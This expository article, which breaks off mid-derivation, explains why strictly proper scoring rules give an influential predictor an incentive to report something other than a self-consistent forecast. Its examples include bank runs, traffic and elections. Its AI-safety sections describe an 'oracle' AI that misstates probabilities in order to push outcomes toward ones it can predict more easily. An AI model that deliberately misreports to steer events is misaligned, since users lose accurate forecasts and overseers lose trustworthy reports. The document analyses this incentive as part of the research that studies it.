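# Why strictly proper scoring rules do not make a predictor self-consistent when its prediction changes the outcome

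## Scoring rules and predictions that affect their own outcome

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. It takes the probability that a predictor, human or machine, gave to each possible outcome, along with the outcome that occurred, and produces a number. That number can serve as a grade, a payment or the training signal for a machine-learning system. Meteorologists developed much of the method to check weather forecasts. The standard rules are strictly proper, which means that a predictor maximizes its expected score only by stating the probabilities it actually believes.

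The guarantee holds as long as the forecast has no effect on the event. This is true of rain forecasts, but a prediction that a bank will fail can help cause the failure. Suppose a newspaper prints the probability of a run on a certain bank. Depositors see the figure before deciding whether to withdraw their money, so a high figure makes a run more likely and a low one makes it less likely. The probability of a run therefore depends on what the newspaper prints. At best, the printed figure is still right after depositors have reacted to it. Such a prediction is called self-consistent, or a fixed point.

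Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the report with the highest expected score is not self-consistent (a fixed point), even when exactly one fixed point exists.

### Scoring a forecast that changes nothing

A scoring rule S(p, i) gives the reward a predictor receives for reporting the distribution p when outcome i occurs. If outcomes follow a distribution q, the expected score S(p, q) is the average of these rewards, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities under q. A rule is strictly proper if, for every q, S(p, q) is highest only at p = q. If a rule is merely proper, other reports can tie with the honest one.

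With only two outcomes, a single number p describes a distribution, where p is the reported probability that the event happens (outcome 1) and 1 − p is the reported probability that it does not (outcome 0). Two scoring rules are the most common in the literature. Under the quadratic or Brier rule, the predictor loses the square of its error, so S(p, 1) = −(1 − p)² and S(p, 0) = −p². Under the logarithmic rule, it receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so S(p, 1) = ln p and S(p, 0) = ln(1 − p). Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the technical-report version of a 2007 article, credit the first rule to Brier in 1950 and date the second back at least to Good in 1952. Their Brier score adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so it is exactly twice the one given here, but doubling every score does not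 change the ranking of reports.

Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.3 and the predictor's report does not change it. Under the Brier rule, an honest report of 0.3 has an expected score of −(0.3 × 0.49) − (0.7 × 0.09) = −0.21, which is higher than the −0.22 for reporting 0.2 or 0.4 and the −0.25 for reporting 0.5. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest report also has the highest expected score of the three reports compared, at about −0.611, against −0.639 for 0.2 and −0.632 for 0.4.

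It is easy to invent a sensible-looking scoring rule that is not proper. One such rule gives the predictor a score equal to the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. If the true probability of an event is 0.3, a report of p has an expected score of 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p), or 0.7 − 0.4p. This is highest at p = 0, so the predictor does best by reporting that the event is impossible. Gneiting and Raftery discuss this linear score as intuitively appealing but improper. Another rule gives a score of 1 if the outcome the predictor rated more likely occurs, and otherwise 0. This rule is proper but not strictly proper. When the true probability is 0.3, every report below 0.5 has the same expected score of 0.7, so the predictor has no reason to choose 0.3 over the others.

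### The convex curve behind every proper rule

All strictly proper scoring rules share one geometric form, and almost everything known about predictors that influence outcomes uses it. On a graph of expected score against the true probability q, each report p has its own straight line, q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0), which runs from S(p, 0) at q = 0 to S(p, 1) at q = 1.

Strict properness now has a visual meaning: above each point q, the highest line is the one that belongs to the report p = q. Taken together, the highest points trace a curve, G(q) = S(q, q), the expected score of a report that is true. Call it the honest-score function. A curve that forms the upper edge of a family of straight lines can only bend upward, so G is convex, and for a strictly proper rule it is strictly convex, with no flat or straight stretches. Each report's line touches the curve at the point where the report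 is true and lies below it everywhere else. It is the tangent there. In symbols,

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)·(q − p),

where g(p) is the slope of G at p. (Where G has a kink, any line that touches the curve there without crossing it will do, and its slope is a subgradient.) The construction also works backwards. Draw any strictly convex curve, pay the predictor according to its tangents, and the result is a strictly proper rule. Choosing a scoring rule therefore amounts to choosing a convex curve.

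For example, under the Brier rule with a true probability of 0.3, a report of 0.4 selects the tangent at 0.4, where the curve has height −0.24 and slope −0.2. At 0.3, this tangent has height −0.24 + (−0.2)(−0.1) = −0.22, which is the expected score found above. The curve's height at 0.3 is −0.21, so the misreport lowers the expected score by 0.01. This gap between the curve and the tangent is called the divergence, D(p, q) = G(q) − S(p, q).

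| | Brier rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the event happens, S(p, 1) | −(1 − p)² | ln p |
| Reward if it does not, S(p, 0) | −p² | ln(1 − p) |
| Honest-score function, G(p) | p² − p | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) |
| Slope, g(p) | 2p − 1 | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
| Curvature, the derivative of g | 2 | 1/(p(1 − p)) |
| Divergence, D(p, q) | (p − q)² | q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) |

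Both curves are lowest at one half, where an honest predictor is least certain of the outcome and has the worst expected score.

The slope g(p) is how much higher the predictor scores if the event happens than if it does not. Setting q = 1 and q = 0 in the formula gives S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)g(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − p·g(p), which differ by g(p). For example, a predictor that has reported 0.9 under the Brier rule scores 0.8 higher if the event occurs. This stake in the outcome does no harm as long as the predictor cannot affect the outcome.

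For reports close to the truth, the divergence (the expected score lost by misreporting) is roughly half the curvature times the squared error. Under the Brier rule, an error of one percentage point lowers the expected score by 0.0001 whether the true probability is 50% or 5%. Under the logarithmic rule, the same error lowers it by about 0.0002 at 50% and about 0.001 at 5%, and a predictor that declares an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if the event happens.

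The same geometric picture applies with more than two outcomes, but in more dimensions. The report p and the truth q become lists of probabilities, G becomes a bowl-shaped surface, and the tangent line becomes a tangent plane. g(p) becomes a vector, the gradient, and the formula uses its dot product with q − p.

According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave the first general characterization of proper scoring rules in 1956, for finitely many outcomes, Hendrickson and Buehler extended it to continuous quantities in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery completed it in 2007. The version for finitely many outcomes is usually named after Leonard Savage, who used proper scoring rules in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

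### When the report moves the outcome

In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1981) recalled that his 1956 paper was about how to pay a forecaster so that he reveals his actual subjective probabilities and carries out the experiments his client would want. McCarthy had in mind a weatherman, who can study the weather but cannot change it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes McCarthy's explicit assumption that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is the person who pays for the forecast. Most later work on scoring rules relies on the same assumption.

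Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction's effect on its outcome by adding an influence function f to the theory. For a report p, f(p) is the distribution of outcomes once the predictor has reported p. They assume that the predictor knows f and that the principal does not. If the outcome also depends on other things the predictor is unsure about, f(p) is the average over that uncertainty. A report is a fixed point if f(p) = p. The expected score of a report is now S(p, f(p)), where p is both the forecast being scored and a cause of the outcome. An optimal report, called "performatively optimal" in the literature, maximises this expected score.

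Their own illustration is the bank. They let the probability of a run depend on the printed probability p through

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these three figures are fixed points, meaning that each is correct if the newspaper prints it. If the newspaper prints any other figure, the readers' reaction makes it wrong. For example, if it prints 0.3, the probability of a run becomes 0.246, and if it prints 0.7, the probability becomes 0.718.

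Suppose the newspaper's expert is paid by the Brier rule. The three fixed points give expected scores of −0.09, −0.24 and −0.09. Announcing that the run is certain raises its probability to 0.946 and gives an expected score of −0.054, the highest that any report can reach. Because the announcement also makes the outcome easier to predict, the expert maximises its expected score by printing 100%, even though it knows that this figure is more than five percentage points too high.

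A cubic is awkward to reason with, and most of what matters already appears in a straight line. The linear influence model sets

f(p) = p* + α(p − p*),

where p* is the fixed point and α the strength of the influence. An equivalent form is f(p) = (1 − α)p* + αp, a weighted average of p* and whatever the predictor reports. At α = 0 the report changes nothing and the classical theory applies. At α = 1 every report comes true. A negative α describes a forecast that works against itself, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads. Oesterheld and colleagues use the model in their simulations with α between 0 and 1, because for negative values the formula can produce probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1 unless p* is suitably placed.

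If p* = 0.3 and α = 0.5, a report of 0.5 produces a probability of 0.4. The report's inaccuracy, |p − f(p)|, is 0.1, while its distance from the fixed point, |p − p*|, is 0.2. The two quantities can differ greatly. With α = 0.9, a report of 0.8 produces a probability of 0.75, so the report is wrong by only 0.05 even though it is 0.5 away from the fixed point and has moved the probability 0.45 away from it. In the linear model with α between 0 and 1, the inaccuracy is always (1 − α) times the distance from the fixed point.

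Outside the linear model, the usual way to limit a predictor's influence is to bound how much f can magnify differences between reports. If changing the report by some amount never changes the outcome distribution by more than L times that amount, then L is a Lipschitz constant of f. For the linear model, the smallest such L is |α|. With more than two outcomes, distances between distributions are Euclidean. For two outcomes, the Euclidean distance is √2 times the difference in probability.

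### Why self-consistency is the standard of honesty

When a report can change the outcome, "say what you believe" is ambiguous, because the predictor holds a different belief for each report it might make. Oesterheld and colleagues choose the interpretation that serves the user, in which the report should match the predictor's belief given that it makes that report. The user sees the forecast after it has been made, so they need a number that accounts for the forecast's own effect. They can plan around the stated number if the gap between the report p and the resulting probability f(p) is zero or small. If nothing limits the gap, a stated 20% is compatible with a real chance of 5% or 60%, and the user can conclude nothing from it.

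This assumes that the predictor has beliefs definite enough for a report to match or fail to match them, which Oesterheld and colleagues explicitly assume for AI systems. It also assumes that the predictor is competent. A fixed point matches the predictor's own beliefs about what will follow from the report, so if those beliefs are inaccurate, the report will be sincere but wrong.

Even with both assumptions in place, a self-consistent prediction may be harmful. In the bank example, 0.1 and 0.9 are both fixed points, so a newspaper that prints 90% makes an accurate forecast but very probably causes the bank to fail. The Brier rule gives both reports the same expected score, so the payment provides no incentive to choose the one that would probably keep the bank solvent. A wrong forecast can also leave people better off. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19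 infections that leads governments to impose distancing or start vaccinating, after which infections do not rise.

For very capable systems, Oesterheld and colleagues would prefer a predictor that ignores its influence on the outcome or, failing that, one that picks good fixed points over bad ones. They still value self-consistency, because if users could rely on a predictor to report fixed points, they could ask it only questions that have a single, desirable fixed point.

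### Where the question came from

The result grew out of work on AI safety. One proposal for using very capable AI systems at lower risk is to build them as "oracles", which answer questions or make forecasts but pursue no goals of their own in the world. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues examined the idea in 2012, and Nick Bostrom gave it a chapter in 2014. A strictly proper scoring rule seems like the natural objective for such a system. Developers already use one to train large language models, since the cross-entropy loss they minimise is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

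Researchers on oracles knew that a published forecast can alter events. Most tried to remove this influence, for instance by asking the oracle about a hypothetical world in which nobody reads its answer. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no earlier work on whether an oracle would report a fixed point if it could influence events and was rewarded by a proper scoring rule. An online post in December 2022 gave the answer for two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues then published the answer for any finite number of outcomes at the 39th Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2023.

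By then, machine-learning researchers had a theory of a closely related problem. Perdomo and colleagues introduced it in 2020 as performative prediction, which concerns models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own use produces. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss when the data produced by its use are held fixed and all models are evaluated on them. They showed that the two can differ.

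The scoring-rule problem is a special case of performative prediction in which the predictor chooses a probability distribution instead of a model's parameters. In this case, a stable report is the same as a fixed point. If the distribution f(p) is held constant, a strictly proper rule gives its highest expected score to the report equal to f(p), so p is stable only if p = f(p). We can also ask how far a prediction is from the distribution it produces, which makes little sense for parameters in general. Researchers in performative prediction usually take the loss function as given and look for ways to minimise it, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether any choice of scoring rule makes honest reporting optimal.

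## When a self-consistent prediction exists

A predictor can report a fixed point only if the influence function f has one. With two outcomes, f always has one if it is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. Let h(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the event's probability exceeds the report. At p = 0, h equals f(0), which cannot be negative because it is a probability. At p = 1, h equals f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere from p = 0 to p = 1, and h(p) = 0 means that f(p) = p.

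Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, present the argument as a drawing exercise. A square has the report along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, and the two are equal along its diagonal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, unless the pencil leaves the paper or the square. Each point of contact is a self-consistent prediction.

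The proof also covers cases where a higher forecast makes the event less likely. Suppose forecasts of a traffic jam keep drivers away, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. A forecast of 0.6 produces a probability of 0.42 and a forecast of 0.4 produces 0.58, but a forecast of 0.5 produces 0.5. A predictor that knows f can find a self-consistent forecast by bisection. It evaluates h at the middle of the interval, keeps a half on which h changes sign, and repeats. Ten halvings narrow the search to an interval less than 0.001 wide.

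### Brouwer's theorem

With three outcomes, a report is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. With more outcomes, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called a simplex. In both cases, a report can differ from the resulting probabilities in many directions, so the intermediate value theorem is no longer enough. Oesterheld and colleagues instead use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that every continuous influence function over finitely many outcomes has at least one self-consistent report. By that theorem, if a non-empty set in a finite-dimensional space is convex, closed and bounded, then every continuous function from the set to itself has a fixed point.

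If the set fails any one of the conditions, f may have no fixed point. Convexity requires the set to contain every mixture of its members, and the set of all probability distributions meets this requirement because any mixture of two distributions is itself a distribution. Suppose an election has three candidates and f(p₁, p₂, p₃) = (p₃, p₁, p₂), so each candidate's actual chance is the one the forecast gave to the previous candidate, with the third counted as coming before the first. The only fixed point gives each candidate one third. If the forecaster had to give at least one candidate no chance, the permitted forecasts would form only the outline of the triangle of all possible forecasts. That outline is not convex, and f rotates it, so no permitted forecast is a fixed point.

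A closed set contains its limits, which here include the probabilities 0 and 1. If f(p) = p/2 and the rules prohibit reporting exactly 0, every permitted report is twice the probability that results from it. Probabilities are always bounded, but other quantities may not be. If publishing a price forecast of x always leads to a price of x + 1, no forecast is right. The set of all distributions over finitely many outcomes is convex, closed and bounded, so the only substantial assumption left is that f is continuous.

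### The dispute over public predictions

Social scientists argued about this question long before anyone connected it with scoring rules. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, claimed that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he reasoned that a forecast published with authority causes economic activity that changes the outcome. One of his illustrations was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to travel to Dover, Holmes should get off earlier, but Moriarty can anticipate that too, and so on without end.

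Two papers from 1954 used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to argue that correct public predictions are possible in principle. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered prices, and Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which can attract voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing one (an underdog effect). As an example of an underdog effect, suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses half a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 60% would be wrong because the candidate would then get 55%, but a forecast of about 56.7% would be correct.

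Accounts differ on whose work prompted the two papers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present them as a counterpoint to Morgenstern, whereas Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, treats them as a response to the sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 work on self-fulfilling prophecies. Simon wrote that he had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, according to Perdomo (2025) in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

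A public forecaster also needs to know how people will react to the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani were therefore too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulties of social prediction are those a forecaster would face even when keeping the forecast private. Palacio-Vera points out that knowing the reaction includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own correct prediction. In the election example, the correct figure is 58% instead of 56.7% if voters react half as strongly. A correct figure can therefore exist even if no forecaster can find it.

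Other critics disputed the mathematics. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), an article in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, is subtitled as a refutation of Simon's argument. In a 1998 letter, John Barrow, who had criticised Simon in his book *Impossibility*, objected that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete systems such as choices. Strictly, this is true of vote shares. In an electorate of 1,000 people, the share moves in steps of a tenth of a percentage point and may jump over the diagonal. But if no more than one voter changes sides at any given published figure, some figure is wrong by at most one voter's share. The objection has less force against a probability forecast, because the probability of a run on the bank can vary continuously with the printed figure even though the run itself either happens or does not.

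Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work in a general equilibrium model with uncertainty, where all markets clear together. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that in most cases of self-defeating public prediction at least one correct prediction exists conceptually. The two positions are compatible, because Jordan found only that a correct prediction can fail to exist, not that it usually does.

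### When there is only one fixed point

Brouwer's theorem doesn't establish how many fixed points there are or how to find them. Limiting the predictor's influence resolves both questions. If f has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, any two different reports produce distributions that are closer together than the reports are. So there can't be two fixed points, because f would leave both unchanged and therefore wouldn't bring them closer.

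Banach's fixed-point theorem also gives a way to find the fixed point. The predictor starts from any report, works out the distribution it would produce, uses that distribution as the next report, and repeats. After k rounds, the distance from the fixed point is at most Lᵏ times the starting distance. In the linear influence model with p* = 0.3 and α = 0.5, a start at 0.9 leads to 0.6, then 0.45, then 0.375, and after ten rounds the remaining distance is about 0.0006. In the traffic example, where α = −0.8, a start at 0.9 leads to 0.18, then 0.756, then 0.295. Each report falls on the opposite side of 0.5 from the one before, with an error a fifth smaller. A predictor that knows f can do the whole calculation before publishing anything. Machine-learning researchers also study the same steps as a way of retraining a model after each release.

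If L is below 1, f has exactly one fixed point, but f can also have exactly one when L is not below 1. For example, if f(p) = 1 − p, then L = 1 and the only fixed point is 0.5, although applying f repeatedly from 0.9 just alternates between 0.1 and 0.9. If f(p) = p, L is also 1, but every report is a fixed point.

The bank-run function's steepest slope is about 1.245, near p = 0.53, which exceeds the limit modestly but by enough to allow more than one fixed point. At its fixed points of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the slopes are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64. Where the slope is between −1 and 1, repeated application moves nearby reports toward the fixed point, and where it is above 1, it moves them away. A start at 0.5 leads to 0.476, 0.446, 0.410 and eventually to 0.1, while a start at 0.7 leads to 0.718, 0.738 and eventually to 0.9. A report stays at 0.6 only if it starts exactly there. The method still finds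 a correct forecast from any starting figure, but the starting figure now determines whether the bank probably survives or probably fails under that forecast.

### When the response jumps

If f is not continuous, it may have no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised version of their Covid-19 example in which a government imposes distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds 1/2. Distancing keeps infections low, and without it there are many, so f(p) = 1 when p ≤ 1/2 and f(p) = 0 when p > 1/2. Every forecast of 50% or less is therefore too low, and every higher forecast is too high. The smallest possible error is 0.5.

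A report can be nearly correct even when no fixed point exists. Boeken and colleagues also describe a function that produces a distribution P₀ if the forecaster reports exactly P₁, and P₁ after every other report. No report is correct here either, but one extremely close to P₁ is almost perfect.

Uncertainty about the reaction can remove a jump, because f(p) is an average over whatever the predictor does not know. Suppose the predictor considers the government's threshold equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Then f falls in a straight line from 1 at a report of 0.4 to 0 at a report of 0.6, and 0.5 is a fixed point. This fixed point is fragile, since a report of 0.55 would produce a probability of 0.25. The prediction of 0.5 is also correct only relative to what the predictor knows, and would stop being correct if the government announced its threshold. Fixed thresholds are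 common in practice. Perdomo mentions school counsellors, who often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a set level.

Boeken and colleagues instead ask for separate forecasts with and without distancing. Other recent proposals keep the original question but change what counts as an answer.

### Random forecasts and sets of forecasts

Perdomo allows f to be discontinuous and unknown to the predictor, but he lets the predictor choose its number at random and requires only that its errors average out over a collection of tests. Each test c gives a case a weight based on its known features x and the announced number p. For every test, the average of c(x, p)(y − p) must be within a small tolerance of zero, where y is the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. If the only test weights all cases equally, the average forecast just has to be close to the frequency of the event.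 Richer collections also require the errors to average out when, for example, some kinds of patient count for more than others.

The method uses existing algorithms that keep the weighted errors small over many rounds of forecasting, even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Perdomo runs one of these algorithms for n rounds on people's real reactions, which produces n forecasting rules, and then answers each new case with one of those rules drawn at random. With high probability, the average weighted error stays within a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This goes beyond the 1954 papers, which proved that a correct prediction exists but did not explain how to learn it from data.

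Perdomo's example shows how much weaker the guarantee is than a fixed point. Let f(p) = p + 0.01 for reports up to 1/2 and p − 0.01 above it. No report is correct, but a predictor can announce 1/2 half of the time and a slightly higher number the other half, so that its errors of 0.01 in opposite directions cancel. The same mixture works in the Covid-19 case, where the outbreak happens half of the time and the average forecast is about one half, but each announcement is wrong by about 0.5. A reader who knew the pattern could tell whether an outbreak was coming by checking whether the forecast was 0.5 or 0.5001. Perdomo's concrete guarantees use tests whose weights change continuously with the forecast, so they give 0.5 and 0.5001 almost the same weight. In Perdomo's example, the mixture also has an expected squared error of about 1/4, close to the worst possible, whereas always announcing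 0 or always announcing 1 would give 0.01.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, is more concerned about questions with too many fixed points, because choosing among them gives an AI system a way to steer events. He proposes that the system report a set of probabilities. The function f must now describe the reaction to every possible set, including the empty one, which stands for declining to answer. A set C is self-consistent if

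C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

In other words, whichever part of the answer readers adopt, the resulting probability lies in C, and every value in C results from readers adopting some part of the answer. Enlarging C can only add reactions to the right-hand side, so by the Knaster–Tarski theorem a smallest self-consistent set exists, even if f is not continuous. The system reports that set, so it has no choice to make.

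The definition gives an answer even in the Covid-19 case. Suppose that the government does nothing if it receives no forecast and imposes distancing if any value in the reported set exceeds 1/2. With no forecast, an outbreak is certain, so C must contain 1. If the forecast is 1, the government imposes distancing and prevents the outbreak, so C must also contain 0. The remaining subsets add no new values, so the answer is the set {0, 1}. This answer is correct however readers interpret it, but it gives them very little information.

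In Heitzig's worked example, a start-up's chance of success depends on the published forecast, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. If the system gives no answer, the chance is 0.4. The smallest self-consistent set then covers roughly 0.10 to 0.26, with some isolated points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because reactions that start from 0.4 drift down towards 0.1. A variant that must include every single-number fixed point gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better. The system no longer makes a choice, but its designers must choose a rule, and in this example the rule determines whether the founder hears that her prospects are poor or that they could be almost anything.

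None of these results involves a scoring rule. Brouwer's theorem depends only on f and the set of possible reports, and it shows that a truthful report exists. Whether a predictor gains by giving that report depends on the scoring rule.

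## Why the best-scoring report is not the fixed point

The divergence D(p, q) is the expected score lost by a misreport, G(q) − S(p, q). Putting f(p), the distribution that the report produces, in place of q and rearranging gives

S(p, f(p)) = G(f(p)) − D(p, f(p)).

The first term, G(f(p)), is the expected score for reporting the resulting distribution truthfully. We call it the outcome value because it depends only on the distribution the report produces. The second term is the penalty for misreporting that distribution.

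If the report has no influence on the outcome, the outcome value is fixed, and the predictor can raise its score only by reducing the penalty. With influence, the predictor can also raise the outcome value, but it may have to accept some penalty to do so.

Under the Brier rule, the formula becomes

S(p, f(p)) = −f(p)(1 − f(p)) − (p − f(p))².

Boeken and colleagues identify the two parts as the variance of the outcome and the bias of the forecast. The variance is largest when the event has a probability of one half and falls to zero as the event becomes certain or impossible. A predictor scored by the Brier rule therefore gains by making the event easier to predict, whether by making it more likely or less likely.

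A forecaster can sometimes steer the outcome with a false forecast and receive no penalty for it. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who predicts traffic on two roads, one of them hard to predict. By falsely predicting a terrible jam on that road, the forecaster sends every driver to the other one, where its forecast is accurate. Nobody can check the false forecast, because nobody takes the road. In a numerical version adapted from Othman and Sandholm (2010), an event has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another, and a decision maker picks the action with the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to the first action and an expected Brier score of −0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first action and 25% for the second, the decision maker picks the second and the expected score rises to about −0.19.

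A predictor that gives a single probability for a single event cannot avoid the penalty for error in this way. Any gap between p and f(p) incurs a penalty, so leaving the fixed point improves its score only if the outcome value rises by more than that penalty.

### A small misreport costs almost nothing

In the linear influence model with p* = 0.6 and α = 0.25, f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p. Five possible reports compare as follows under the Brier rule.

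| Report | Resulting probability | Outcome value | Penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6000 | −0.24000 | 0 | −0.24000 |
| 0.61 | 0.6025 | −0.23949 | 0.00006 | −0.23955 |
| 0.65 | 0.6125 | −0.23734 | 0.00141 | −0.23875 |
| 0.70 | 0.6250 | −0.23438 | 0.00562 | −0.24000 |
| 0.80 | 0.6500 | −0.22750 | 0.02250 | −0.25000 |

Raising the report from 0.60 to 0.61 improves the outcome value by about 0.0005 and adds a penalty about a ninth as large. Raising it to 0.65, five times as far, improves the outcome value slightly more than five times as much, but the penalty is 25 times as large. The best report is 0.65. A report of 0.70 does exactly as well as the honest 0.60, and anything higher does worse.

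The same comparison works for any smooth f and any smooth strictly proper rule. Suppose the predictor moves its report a small distance d away from the fixed point. The resulting probability moves by about f′(p*)·d, so the outcome value changes by about g(p*)·f′(p*)·d. The report now differs from the resulting probability by about (1 − f′(p*))·d, and the penalty is roughly half the curvature times the square of that difference. Unless g(p*)·f′(p*) is zero, this penalty is smaller than the change in outcome value when d is small enough, because it scales with d² rather than d. A small enough step in the right direction therefore raises the expected score.

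The predictor reports 0.65 because no other report has a higher expected score, even though it correctly calculates that the event will then have a probability of 0.6125. Its expected score is only 0.00125 higher than at the fixed point, while its report is off by 3.75 percentage points. A predictor that maximises its score only roughly might stay at the fixed point or overshoot the optimum.

The square used to prove that fixed points exist, with the report along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, also shows why the predictor moves away from them. Draw contour lines on the square, each joining points (p, q) with the same expected score S(p, q). The predictor's best report is where the graph of f meets the highest contour. On the diagonal, the report equals the probability, so changing the report slightly while holding the probability fixed has no first-order effect on the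 score. The contours therefore cross the diagonal horizontally, except where g is zero. If the graph of f slopes as it crosses the diagonal at such a horizontal point, it also crosses the contour there, so reports slightly to one side of the fixed point score higher.

### The condition for an optimal report

To find the best report exactly, start from the tangent formula, S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p), and differentiate it with respect to p:

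g(p) + g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)(f′(p) − 1) = g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, this derivative must be zero there, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p).

The left-hand side is the error, which is positive if the predictor overstates the event's probability. On the right, f′(p) measures how strongly the outcome responds to a small change in the report. The slope g(p) is the predictor's stake in the event, and the curvature g′(p) determines how much misreporting lowers its expected score. The error is larger when the outcome responds more strongly or the predictor has more at stake, and smaller when misreporting lowers the score more. In the example, f′(p) is 0.25, the stake at the report of 0.65 is 0.3, and the Brier rule's curvature is 2. The formula gives 0.25 × 0.3/2 = 0.0375, which is the gap between 0.65 and 0.6125.

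Whether the best report overstates or understates the probability depends on the sign of α and on whether p* is above or below 0.5. Suppose a forecast of a traffic jam keeps drivers away, with p* = 0.6 and α = −0.5, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. The best report under the Brier rule is 0.575, which understates the risk, so more people drive and the true probability of a jam rises to 0.6125, as before. The expected score is also the same, −0.23875. In both cases, making the jam more likely improves the expected score because the jam is already more likely than not, and a likelier jam is easier to predict. If p* were 0.4 instead, the best report would overstate the risk to make the jam less likely.

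A report that satisfies the condition is only a candidate for the best report, and it could also be the worst. If the best report is 0 or 1, it may not satisfy the condition, because the predictor might score better with a number below 0 or above 1 if that were allowed.

### A trader who moves the price

The condition has a close parallel in a betting market. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and a trader can buy contracts at gradually rising prices. If the trader cannot affect the event, it should buy until the price in dollars reaches the probability it assigns to the event. That price reveals its belief, much as a report does under a strictly proper rule. The parallel can be made exact when a formula called a cost function sets the prices. *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2017) describes such markets as equivalent to scoring rules that elicit expected values,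 and an event's probability is the expected value of a contract that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

For the Brier rule, the matching market opens at a price of 0.5 and offers 0.02 contracts for each cent of price increase. Reporting p corresponds to buying contracts until the price reaches p, or selling them if p is below 0.5. The trader then holds 2p − 1 contracts, which is the stake g(p). The curvature g′(p) is the number of contracts offered per unit of price.

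Now suppose the trader's purchases influence the event, as in the example with p* = 0.6 and α = 0.25. By the time the price reaches 0.60, the trader holds 0.2 contracts. To push the price to 0.61, it buys another 0.02 at an average of 60.5 cents each. This raises the probability to 0.6025, so each contract is worth 60.25 cents and the trader loses $0.00005 on the new ones. But the 0.2 contracts it already held each gain a quarter of a cent, or $0.0005 in total. The net gain of $0.00045 equals the increase in the Brier score between reports of 0.60 and 0.61.

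The trader continues to buy at a loss until the price reaches 0.65, where the loss on the next contract equals the gain it brings to the contracts already held. Raising the price by another 0.1 cents from there means buying 0.002 contracts that each cost 3.75 cents more than they are worth, while the 0.3 contracts already held gain 0.025 cents each. The total loss and the total gain are both $0.000075. In the traffic example, buying makes the event less likely, which reduces the value of the contracts the trader already owns. The trader therefore stops at 0.575, even though contracts at that price are worth more than they cost.

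The parallel also shows that a change to a scoring rule can leave a weather forecaster's incentives the same but reverse the direction in which an influential forecaster pushes the outcome. Suppose the principal adds a bonus of 1 to the Brier score whenever the event happens. In the market, this is like giving the trader one free contract. If the trader cannot influence the event, the free contract does not affect which other contracts are worth buying, so the rule remains strictly proper and honest reports remain optimal. But the stake rises from 2p − 1 to 2p, which matters to a predictor that can influence the event. With p* = 0.3 and α = 0.25, such a predictor reports 0.2 under the plain Brier rule and lowers the probability of the event to 0.275. With the bonus, it reports 0.45 and raises the probability to 0.3375.

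### The Brier rule with linear influence

For the linear influence model, the plain Brier score is a quadratic function of the report, so the best report has a closed form:

p = ((1 − α)p* − α/2)/(1 − 2α).

The formula holds when α is below 1/2 and the result lies between 0 and 1. It is easier to interpret after subtracting one half from both sides:

p − 1/2 = (p* − 1/2)(1 − α)/(1 − 2α).

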